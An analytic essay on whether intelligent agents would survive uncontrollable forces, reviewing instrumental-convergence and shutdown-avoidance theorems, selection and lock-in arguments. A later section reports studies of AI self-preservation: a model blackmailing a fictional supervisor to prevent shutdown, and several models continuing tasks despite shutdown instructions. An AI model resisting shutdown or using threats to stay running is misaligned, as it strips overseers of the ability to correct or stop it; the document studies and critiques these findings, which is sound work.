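# Would a sufficiently intelligent agent survive forces it cannot control? The survival assumption in long-run arguments about AI

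## What does it mean to say that an intelligent agent will survive?

The survival assumption is the premise, stated or not, that an intelligent agent lasts long enough for a predicted outcome to occur. It matters most in arguments about the long-run future of artificial intelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that advanced systems will gather resources whatever their purposes, that they may spread through the galaxy, and that institutions built from them could hold a civilisation's values fixed for millions of years. All of this takes time, and a flood, a war, a rival or a mistake of its own may destroy the agent first. Whether an agent's intelligence would keep it in existence is a separate question from what it would do if nothing stopped it. The question of survival is hard to pose clearly because "agent", "survive" and "cannot control" all have readings that lead to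 different answers.

### Agents and intelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions because it expects them to further its goals. A person is an agent, and so is a program that plans a delivery route and replans when a road closes. A company is arguably one too. A thermostat is not, because it has no expectations about what its actions will do.

Intelligence is harder to define. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of it, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares the main candidates. Their own definition, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), has become a standard one in AI theory: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In the formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward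 between 0 and 1. The agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward there, and its intelligence is its success across all the environments that a computer could in principle simulate. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word in a similar sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

Neither definition mentions survival. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, destruction counts only as lost reward, so an agent that collects most of its reward early and then perishes still scores well. An agent can also do very well across the whole range of environments but happen to live in one where water destroys it on the third move. Legg and Hutter remark, while discussing tests for animals, that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They do quote one psychologist,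 Anne Anastasi, who defined intelligence as the abilities required for survival and advancement within a culture. But her definition doesn't help here, because it makes the claim that intelligent agents survive true by definition, so the claim predicts nothing.

### What has to survive

Suppose an agent that schedules trains for a national railway runs on servers beside a river, and a flood ruins the servers. Has the agent survived?

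If the agent is the flooded machines, it has not survived. But perhaps the railway keeps a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) in another city and starts it the next morning. It would lack whatever the flooded system had learned since the copy was made. If there is no copy, the railway might give the same objectives to a different model from another supplier, in which case only the goals survive. Or the agent might have designed its own replacement, with somewhat altered objectives, which then takes over. Whether that successor counts as survival depends on how much the objectives changed.

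Real accidents differ in the same way. In April 2023 a cooling pipe leaked in a Paris data centre that housed Google servers, causing water and fire damage, and Google Cloud (2023) recorded an incident lasting just over 27 hours. A 2025 battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon did more lasting harm, destroying 96 government systems, of which 95 had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, the officials' shared file store, which lost 858 terabytes of data. Backups did not keep the other systems running, and none of the 96 had server disaster recovery in place, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. A week after the fire, technicians had restored only 110 of the 647 systems affected by the outage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government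 Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. An agent housed in one of the backed-up systems could have survived as a file but been unable to act.

AI companies now create this condition on purpose. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least the company's lifetime. It still retires old models from service because of the cost of keeping them all available. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full procedure, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Stored weights choose no actions and can run again only if somebody starts them, and the promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does.

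A functional definition fits these cases best: survival is the continued existence of whatever carries the agent's goals forward, whether that is one machine, a set of copies or an institution. Anyone who claims that an agent will survive then has to specify the carrier. The definition centres on goals because, as Bostrom argues, software agents can switch bodies and duplicate themselves. Preserving one particular implementation therefore need not matter much to them, and continuity of goals becomes a key aspect of survival.

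How many agents a disaster can destroy also depends on their goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law be able to penalise AI agents, which requires telling them apart. Its example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, they behave as one agent, and the law has to treat them as one. The same test applies to the flood. If two copies want the trains to run and do not mind which of them does the scheduling, the agent survives the loss of one copy. If each copy wants to be the one that continues, the loss of either is the loss of an agent.

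In the literature, the broadest candidate for what survives is an institution staffed by AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes one that stores its values redundantly in many places, so that no local accident, such as a river flood, could erase them. But the broader the candidate, the less of the original system has to remain for the claim of survival to be true.

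### Control is relative

An uncontrollable force is a threat that the agent cannot prevent, avoid or withstand with the knowledge, resources and time it has. Doing any one of these is enough for safety. A levee prevents a flood, a copy in a hill town avoids it, and a watertight server hall withstands it. Whether a force is uncontrollable also depends on the choice of carrier, since a flood that the servers cannot escape does not endanger a set of copies spread over three cities.

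Under this definition, whether a threat is controllable depends on the agent and on the moment. An asteroid on course for Earth is uncontrollable with a week's warning, because nobody can design, build and launch a deflection mission in a week. With fifty years' warning the same asteroid may be controllable, since the agent could have time to deflect it or to set up a copy of itself somewhere else. The agent also needs knowledge and resources, because it can't deflect an asteroid that it hasn't detected or has no rockets to reach. Greater intelligence most directly improves knowledge. It helps with resources and time only to the extent that the agent can use better plans to build factories and detect threats earlier.

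Taken literally, a force that an agent cannot control is one that destroys the agent if it arrives, so by definition no agent survives one, however intelligent it is. The claim that an intelligent agent will survive everything it can control is also nearly true by definition, since it fails only if the agent is negligent. The open questions are factual ones about how far intelligence reduces the range of uncontrollable threats and how often the remaining threats occur.

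### Trying, succeeding and lasting

"An intelligent agent will survive" can mean that the agent tries to survive, that it succeeds against a given threat, or that it lasts for a very long time, say a million years. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another, but it does not.

Trying is a fact about the agent's aims and plans. Bostrom holds that agents with very different purposes would share a reason to stay in operation, but his thesis concerns what such agents are likely to pursue, and pursuit can fail. Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement, Anthropic reports; the company goes on retiring models. The railway's agent may have an excellent evacuation plan that takes six hours when the water takes one. (Nor does intelligence guarantee even the trying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in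 *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that one idealised agent avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative.)

A theorem about reinforcement learners, programs that discover by trial which actions bring reward, illustrates the gap between ability and success. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considered learners with a very strong guarantee, that in any computable environment their performance eventually approaches the best possible. To meet that guarantee, a learner must never stop exploring, since an action it has neglected might turn out to be the best one. If no course of action in the learner's actual environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently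 impossible for the learner to bring about. Therefore, either the learner is destroyed or it loses the capacity to bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent in the real world would mean losing many of its other capacities as well.

This result shows that an agent can have a formally flawless ability to learn and still be certain to come to ruin. The standard of optimality offers no protection because it measures performance from whatever situation the learner is in. A learner in an inescapable trap is acting optimally, since nothing it could do from there would go any better. The result does not show that intelligent agents die, because it depends on how ambitious the guarantee is. Cohen and colleagues also present a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor does.

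Surviving one threat is little evidence that an agent will last, because other threats will follow. An agent's own record of survival can also mislead it about how safe it is. Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent perceives nothing and so takes no actions. They examine AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings and is impossible to build. For as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is.

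Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe or kills it with probability 10% at every step. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe world, and after twenty steps it is 89% confident that its world is safe. In the dangerous world, about one agent in eight survives twenty steps, and each of these survivors is also 89% confident that its world is safe. The only evidence that could lower an agent's confidence is its own death, after which it cannot update its beliefs.

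### Survival inside an argument

A convergence argument is an argument that agents that start out different will end up with the same aims, behaviour or outcome. The best-known example is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, according to which an agent that wants to count grains of sand and an agent that wants to compute digits of pi would both have reason to acquire resources. Many such arguments have the form "if an agent is intelligent enough, and nothing destroys it first, outcome X follows". Debate tends to focus on the intelligence condition and on X, but the survival condition can play quite different roles in these arguments.

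The claim that an intelligent agent will survive can be a conclusion supported by reasons. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They cite redundant storage, energy sources that do not need sunlight, and surveillance of possible rivals, each of which a critic can dispute separately. The main limits they name are alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources.

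The same report contains a weaker claim, that institutions of this kind could pursue their values faithfully "until an external source stops them". This claim states survival as a condition, so it would be true even if an external source stopped them within days. Such a condition is fine as long as people who repeat the conclusion also repeat the condition.

Survival can also be an unstated assumption, as learning theory shows. Nearly all of it assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error, according to Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Some theorists make the assumption explicit by resetting the learner to its starting point at intervals. Others build it into the scoring rule. If the rule compares a learner only with what was still possible after its past mistakes, then a learner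 that has trapped itself in a permanently bad state counts as a success. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies the assumption in the routine stipulation that rewards are bounded. This limits every single loss and so rules out fatal mistakes, without any explicit statement that the agent survives.

One way to find such an assumption is to imagine that the agent is destroyed halfway through the story and check whether anything in the argument counts against this. An assumption found this way may well be true, but it has not yet been defended, so the conclusion seems more certain than the stated premises justify.

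The probabilities keep the two parts of the claim separate:

P(survives and X) = P(survives) × P(X given survival)

Suppose a convergence argument gives good grounds for a 90% chance that an agent which lasts a million years will settle the galaxy, and that the agent has a 30% chance of lasting that long. The chance that it lasts and settles the galaxy is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Even if the argument is excellent, then, a forecast that the agent will do both is more likely to be wrong than right. Both probabilities have to refer to the same carrier and the same period, so a survival estimate for stored copies cannot be multiplied by a prediction about what a running system would do. The 27% also applies only to this agent. The chance that any agent settles the galaxy could be higher, because another might do it after this one has gone.

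Agents that last a million years are unlikely to be representative of all intelligent agents, so it would also be a mistake to estimate the 90% by picturing a typical agent. If caution helps agents last, and cautious agents are less inclined to expand, the survivors will settle galaxies less often than typical agents would have if they had lasted.

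## Does intelligence give an agent a reason to survive?

An agent can have a reason to survive without fearing death or caring about itself. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to preserve themselves, whatever their purpose. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) restates his reasoning with a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips and is indifferent to everything else, including itself. The machine predicts that the universe will contain fewer paperclips if someone destroys it than if it keeps working, so it prefers actions that keep it working.

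Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced system whose designers did not explicitly counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He points out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing serves almost everyone's purposes. His own argument starts from an agent whose final goal, which it values for its own sake, extends some way into the future. In many scenarios the agent will be able to act on that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason now to try to survive.

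In this argument, an agent's reason to survive comes from its goal, and intelligence helps the agent recognise that reason. A simple program with a long-term goal may have the same reason to keep running as a superintelligent one, but it is less likely to recognise it.

### Goals that survival does not serve

Bostrom lists self-preservation as one of five convergent instrumental goals, along with preserving one's final goals, improving one's own cognition, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He claims only that these goals are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

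*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the thesis by comparing agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison also suggests exceptions, since a driver going only a short way doesn't need to stop. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose sole goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which has no use for surviving once the milk has arrived. The paper also mentions an agent that wants only to die.

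Less contrived exceptions arise when something else can pursue the agent's goal. If engineers offer the railway a new scheduling agent that pursues the same objectives more competently, the old agent serves its goal best by letting the new one replace it. Bostrom therefore considers preserving final goals to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival.

The scale a designer chooses for rewards can even make an agent an exception. For example, the idealised agent of Martin and colleagues avoids death when its rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. The agent knows its environment exactly and maximises its expected total reward. At every step, the environment assigns probabilities to what the agent might perceive next. These may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. If they add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of never perceiving anything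 again. Death adds nothing to the expected total, so the agent treats it exactly like an endless state with a reward of zero.

Suppose such an agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each of the next ten steps. Living is worth 6 to it and immediate death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the possible rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Living is now worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. In standard reinforcement learning, this subtraction would make no difference because it would lower the value of every course of action equally, but here it lowers only the value of living.

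The subtraction leaves the agent just as intelligent, so its intelligence cannot be what gave it a reason to survive. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use the effect to build agents that would end themselves once they became capable enough to threaten people. They add that a suicidal agent would pose its own risks.

### Proofs about agents with unknown goals

If exceptions exist, it matters how common they are among possible goals. Several theorists have tried to replace Bostrom's "wide range" with a proof.

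Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in each region at every step, some actions use or produce resources, and the agent's utility depends on the final state of each region. Suppose the agent wants paperclips on Earth and is indifferent to Mars. Solar panels on Mars eventually produce more energy than they take to build. Extra energy never reduces the agent's options on Earth, so building the panels never leaves it worse off. If its best plan for Earth needs the energy, it will build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, under very general assumptions, rational agents tend to seize the resources available to them.

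Nothing in this model can destroy the agent, however. The agent stands outside the regions and chooses a complete sequence of actions, which then unfolds as planned. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent would ideally be part of its environment. Because it is not, the model assumes the agent's survival and derives only its pursuit of resources.

According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), most later theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021. Turner and colleagues aim to show that most reward functions, which assign a reward to each state of the world, favour keeping options open. Shutdown closes options, so most reward functions should favour avoiding shutdown.

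A machine with three possible final states shows how the counting works. It can end up switched off, sorting mail or watering crops, and whichever state it reaches is permanent. It first decides whether to let its operators switch it off and, if it stays on, then chooses between mail and crops. Suppose it is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so the machine lets itself be switched off in those two and stays on in the other four. If it could choose among nine occupations rather than two, being off would have the highest reward in only one assignment in ten.

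This result depends on how patient the machine is. Suppose that being off has reward 2 and watering crops has reward 3, but the machine must take one unrewarded step to reach the crops. If it values a reward one step later at a fraction γ of its present value, it stays on only if 3γ is greater than 2, so γ must be above two thirds.

The count also treats all reward functions alike, although developers don't pick them at random. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the count to trained agents. They assumed that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the right behaviour in the situations it met in training. For any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two rewards produces another that favours staying on, if the agent is patient enough. If there are enough alternatives to shutdown, an agent that learned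 one of these functions at random would very probably avoid shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Most people who came across an unattended albino snake would leave it alone, even if nobody had taught them about albino snakes, because they have learned not to steal. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an AI system that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave the albino one than to take it. Thorstad argues that current systems generalise much better than that, though he grants that they do so imperfectly and that developers might do well to include more shutdown requests in training. The counting theorems are therefore most informative about agents whose goals are completely unknown, and developers usually know something about what they have trained.

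In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) derives a stronger conclusion about survival, also for agents with unknown goals. He compares the sets of lotteries open to an agent, where a lottery assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. For example, the trains might have a 60% chance of running on time if the railway's agent is destroyed. If the agent survives, it can leave that chance alone, raise it or lower it. Whatever it wants from the trains, survival gives it every option that destruction does, and usually a better one. Tarsney proves that an agent will almost certainly choose survival if it prefers some outcomes to others and could, by surviving, shift the probabilities at least slightly in every direction.

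The three-state machine accepted shutdown in a third of the assignments, whereas Tarsney's agent almost never would. They differ because the machine may value being off for its own sake, and it cannot get that reward while it is running. Tarsney assumes, with what he calls "a modicum of idealization", that a surviving agent can bring about the same outcomes as a destroyed one by doing nothing. This leaves out agents that care whether they exist.

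Tarsney also proves that his framework has limits. It often cannot predict which of two options an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving even odds on the other two. The other lets it raise the probability of an outcome of its choice to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent between the others prefers the second, because 60% is better than 50%. So even if nearly all agents would choose survival when it required no sacrifice, they may disagree about which safeguards are worth a sacrifice. Tarsney expects the theory to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being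 able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal.

### From having a reason to acting on it

An agent usually has to give something up to survive, and Gallow argues that the usefulness of survival is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

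Suppose an AI agent runs a factory that has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average, and the agent wants to maximise total output. If it uses a tenth of the output for protection that halves the risk, the factory lasts 100 years on average and produces as much as it would in 90 years without protection, so the protection is worthwhile. Using half the output would lower the risk to 0.8%, but the factory would then last 125 years on average and produce only 62.5 years' worth, so the agent should choose the smaller amount of protection. An agent that values survival only for the sake of its output would therefore rationally accept a 1% risk every year, even though it knows how to reduce it.

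Gallow also tests Bostrom's list by drawing an imaginary superintelligent agent's desires at random and asking which choices they would tend to favour. He finds three biases. The agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, because a gamble over many outcomes averages their values and so is seldom the best option. In one three-way choice in his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable option, compared with about 33% and 29% for the other two. The agent also leans towards preserving its desires, since changed desires might lead it to choose something it now likes less. Finally, it leans towards choices that leave it more choices later, for much the same reason that the three-state machine usually stayed on.

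Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of the list, including self-preservation. An agent that disrupts the world may leave less to chance by ending its life than by protecting it. Keeping options open can also be dangerous. Gallow imagines an agent that must either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. The agent can plan to stop before any one of the ten rounds or never to stop, which makes eleven possible plans. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, so an agent equally likely to adopt any of them would play the first round with a probability of ten in eleven. An agent that never stopped would have about a 16% chance of surviving all ten rounds.

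This example does not contradict Tarsney's result, because the safe option leaves the agent alive but with nothing further to decide. When the agent can survive without giving anything up and still have many choices to make, Gallow's counting favours survival too. He and Tarsney disagree mainly about how often real decisions are like this. The roulette game is artificial, but it resembles any risky project that offers many opportunities, such as an early expedition into space.

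Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on the list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On their account, it requires the agent to take the means to the goals it has, and once the agent drops a goal, the requirement no longer applies to that goal. If survival means keeping the same goals, this argument counts against a rational requirement to survive. A defender can answer that an agent often decides whether to permit a change while it still has the old goal and can foresee what the change would mean for that goal. This reply doesn't cover an agent whose goals change without such a decision.

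Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Similarly, survival may be useful to an agent, but its other goals may rule out the available means of surviving.

Thorstad applies this to shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better that way, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do worse otherwise. Thorstad responds that a human request can change which of these the agent expects. His example is his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but prefers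 to drop it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, and an agent that cares about the harm, or about what people want, may then prefer to stop. An agent that cares about neither will not be swayed. The dispute therefore depends on what future agents will value, which is the question that arguments about "almost any goal" were meant to avoid.

Designers may also be able to remove the preference for lasting longer. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where they could extend their own time. The training rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for being equally likely to choose a short life or a long one. They learned to do both almost perfectly, so an agent can be competent and still have no preference for a longer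 life. Thorstad objects that this indifference lowers performance. If a short life yields one coin and a long one yields ten, an indifferent agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects ten. Developers who want the best performance therefore have an incentive to leave the preference in place.

### Do language models resist being shut down?

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about present systems rather than ideal agents. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

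Thorstad calls a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

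Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they clarified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. When they added that the instruction took priority over every other one, the rate fell to 2%.

Ambiguity in the original instructions may explain much of the resistance. The models had a task to finish, and nothing indicated that the shutdown was more than an obstacle to finishing it. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested three leading models with clearer instructions. Resistance disappeared when they explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they said the operators were shutting the models down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

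That last result is hard to reconcile with any attachment to staying in existence, since news of permanent deletion should have made such a model resist more. It fits Bostrom's argument better, because an agent that cares only about its task can welcome a more capable successor. But obedience to a clear instruction explains the result at least as well. The blackmail is harder to attribute to unclear instructions, though Thorstad notes that researchers on all sides regard the existing tests as very limited. None of the models Schlatter and colleagues tested could have caused serious harm by carrying on, and their makers have since released more capable ones.

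### When survival is not among the options

The theorems describe how an agent chooses between a future in which it survives and one in which it does not. An uncontrollable force takes away that choice, so the agent's preference for survival makes no difference to the outcome.

With enough time, an agent that has a reason to survive can gain some ability to do so. Bostrom expects agents to use spare resources for backup systems and defences, and an agent that sees no point in surviving would not build them for that purpose. But the shutdown experiments don't measure how well an agent could protect itself. When o3 and Grok 4 carried on working, the only obstacle was a script on a computer they were already using. A strong inclination to carry on would not have helped either of them if the data centre had lost power.

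## Why do long-run arguments about AI take survival as given?

An agent can have every reason to survive and still be gone within the year, yet most predictions about the far future describe agents that are still there. Finnveden and colleagues write about lock-in, a state in which important features of the long-run future have become settled and very unlikely to change. They start from five rival pictures of what may happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years:

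- Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years.
- Intelligent life spreads through the stars and, under Darwinian pressures, evolves towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- The choices of intelligent life remain so uncertain that nobody can ever predict them for the next thousand years.
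- Societies can stabilise many of their features for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, and early events decide which form lasts.

Every picture of the long-run future except extinction assumes that intelligent life survives. Even permanent unpredictability assumes this, because extinction would make the choices of intelligent life very easy to predict. Finnveden and colleagues defend the possibility of lock-in and think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they accept that one could reasonably argue that extinction, Darwinian convergence or moral convergence is the probable outcome.

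### Moral convergence

The argument that reflection will bring intelligent agents to the same goal goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligent agents go on reflecting about what is worth pursuing.
2. Enough reflection leads them to the same goal, whatever goals they started with.
3. Survival premise: they last until they have reflected enough.

So intelligent life ends up pursuing that goal.

Critics mostly dispute the claim that reflection leads to a single goal. Finnveden and colleagues think it might if some form of moral realism is true, meaning there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes. Reflection might also lead to a single goal if an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, which could give them all a reason to take each other's goals into account.

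The survival premise gets less attention, and it is odd. If an agent survives only as long as its goals do, then an agent that starts out computing digits of pi and comes, through reflection, to care about happiness has not survived. A chain of minds has to last instead, each continuing the reflection that the one before left unfinished.

Reflection can also conflict with other ways of lasting. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution worried about its values drifting could ban philosophy that might change them and, in the extreme case, stop technological progress. If progress stopped too early, the institution might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

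The argument also sets no deadline. If a million years pass without agreement, its defender can say that the agents need to reflect for longer. This protects the claim about reflection from refutation, but it makes the survival premise harder to satisfy because the agents have to last longer.

### Selection

The Darwinian argument uses survival in another way:

1. Agents differ in ways that affect how long they last and how many copies they make.
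2. The copies inherit these differences.
3. Survival premise: the population as a whole does not die out before selection has had time to work.

So nearly all agents will eventually be of the kinds that last and copy themselves best.

This argument doesn't require any particular agent to survive. It relies on many agents failing, so that the kinds better at surviving make up more of the population. Suppose that one self-copying space probe in a thousand is of a kind that leaves 10% more descendants per generation than the others. After a hundred generations, that kind makes up about 93% of the population. If a generation takes a thousand years, because each probe has to reach another star and build copies there, this takes 100,000 years. A disaster that destroyed every probe during that time would end the process, however fit the best ones were.

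Selection may also change behaviour without changing goals. A probe whose final goal is to make paperclips can protect and copy itself as well as one whose only goal is to multiply. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI systems pursue such instrumental goals equally well whatever their final goals, some values would mostly stop outcompeting others. But at some point the first probe has to use resources to make paperclips, which gives a small advantage to a rival that makes none.

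Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, ask what happens when small advantages decide everything. They define a hyper-competitive environment for artificial general intelligences (AGIs) by four conditions:

1. Many AGIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its nearby peers dies.
3. All of them have access to the same technology.
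4. They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

Miller and colleagues suppose that each AGI can rewrite its utility function, which specifies everything it cares about, and that others can at least partly observe the result. An AGI that visibly cares about treating its allies well makes a better ally. If Bill gives 50% of his concern to not betraying his friends and Cindy gives 51%, then, other things being equal, everyone prefers Cindy as an ally. In another example, AGIs meet in random pairs every day, and the more weight an AGI gives to influencing others, the more resources it gets. When many of them barely get enough to survive, competition pushes that weight towards 100%. Miller and colleagues compare this to a perfectly competitive market, in which competition eliminates all of firms' profits.

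The conclusion of this argument covers every AGI that survives. An AGI that keeps its original goal perishes, so it doesn't converge on anything. Even an AGI that adapts survives only in part, since its machinery and memories continue but most of its original goals do not. Miller and colleagues think a former paperclip maximiser would probably keep a little of its old concern for paperclips, because it would have agreed to change only if it expected more paperclips as a result.

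They stress that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility. One function might work best near a black hole and another in the empty space between galaxies. The best choice may also depend on what everyone else has chosen. Suppose that two passive AGIs get 2 units each when they meet, while two aggressive ones fight and get nothing. When an aggressive AGI meets a passive one, the aggressive one gets 3 and the passive one gets 1. Whichever type is rarer then does better, and the two do equally well when each makes up half the population, so competition preserves both. Convergence may also end the competition that produced it, because AGIs with shared values find it easier to cooperate.

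### Selection among an AI system's own parts

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen apply selection to the components of an AI system. They call the result substrate-needs convergence, because it concerns what the system's physical material needs, whatever its goals may be:

1. Hardware wears out, so an AGI that maintains itself must also run the mines, chemical plants and factories that produce its spare parts.
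2. Its components and code change over time, and those that happen to bring about the conditions for their own production become more common.
3. The AGI cannot detect and correct enough of its components' effects on the world to prevent this.
4. The conditions that favour machines, such as the extreme heat used in making chips, are deadly to people.
5. Survival premise: the system, including its factories, keeps running while these effects build up.

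So the machines eventually make Earth uninhabitable for humans. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years. Because the effects are unplanned, the conclusion would apply even to an AGI that wanted to protect people.

The argument depends most on the claim about control. Its defenders say that components have countless effects and that any monitoring system can model only some of them. The system removes the variants whose harm it can detect, leaving the undetectable ones to spread. The defenders compare these variants to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but the parasite still reaches its next host by getting the rat eaten.

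Critics can accept that such pressures exist but deny that they always determine the outcome. Selection needs variation, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction could make copying errors almost impossible, while frequent resets and tests would limit other variation. Human societies already maintain some restraints for generations even though breaking them would benefit somebody. A far more capable system might fail so rarely that nobody should expect a failure even over geological time. Critics also point out that machines could do their hottest and most toxic work elsewhere in the solar system. Defenders reply that some machines would stay on Earth because staying takes fewer resources, and that a population of components can't decide to leave together. The critics' doubts count against the defenders' claim that human extinction is a necessary consequence, but they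 don't refute the argument. Its premises about control and habitat are empirical and could turn out to be false.

The control premise is also in tension with the survival premise. If an AGI cannot control the effects of its own components, those effects might wreck the AGI too. Selection among parts does not protect the whole. Cancer cells, for example, multiply faster than their neighbours until they kill the body. A defender can answer that the damage limits itself, because components that shut down their own factories also stop their own production. This holds when one factory breaks down, but not when all the factories stop at once. The argument therefore needs a loss of control that kills every human but leaves an industrial economy running for centuries.

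### Technology and lock-in

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states the survival condition openly. His technological completion conjecture can serve as the first premise of an argument about the long run:

1. If scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.
2. Survival premise: development does not effectively cease.

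So civilisation eventually obtains all these capabilities.

Bostrom supports the conjecture by arguing that early research priorities matter less over time, because general progress eventually makes a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture would be false if some capability could not be achieved however long people worked on it, or if nobody ever made even that tiny effort to develop a feasible technology.

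The survival premise is separate, and Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that it fails. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at 30%, and says he would consider it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. He adds that scholars who believe the threats are severe may be more likely to write books about them. Civilisation could also collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to exterminate humanity. He expects such a cycle to end eventually, in extinction or in a civilisation that lasts.

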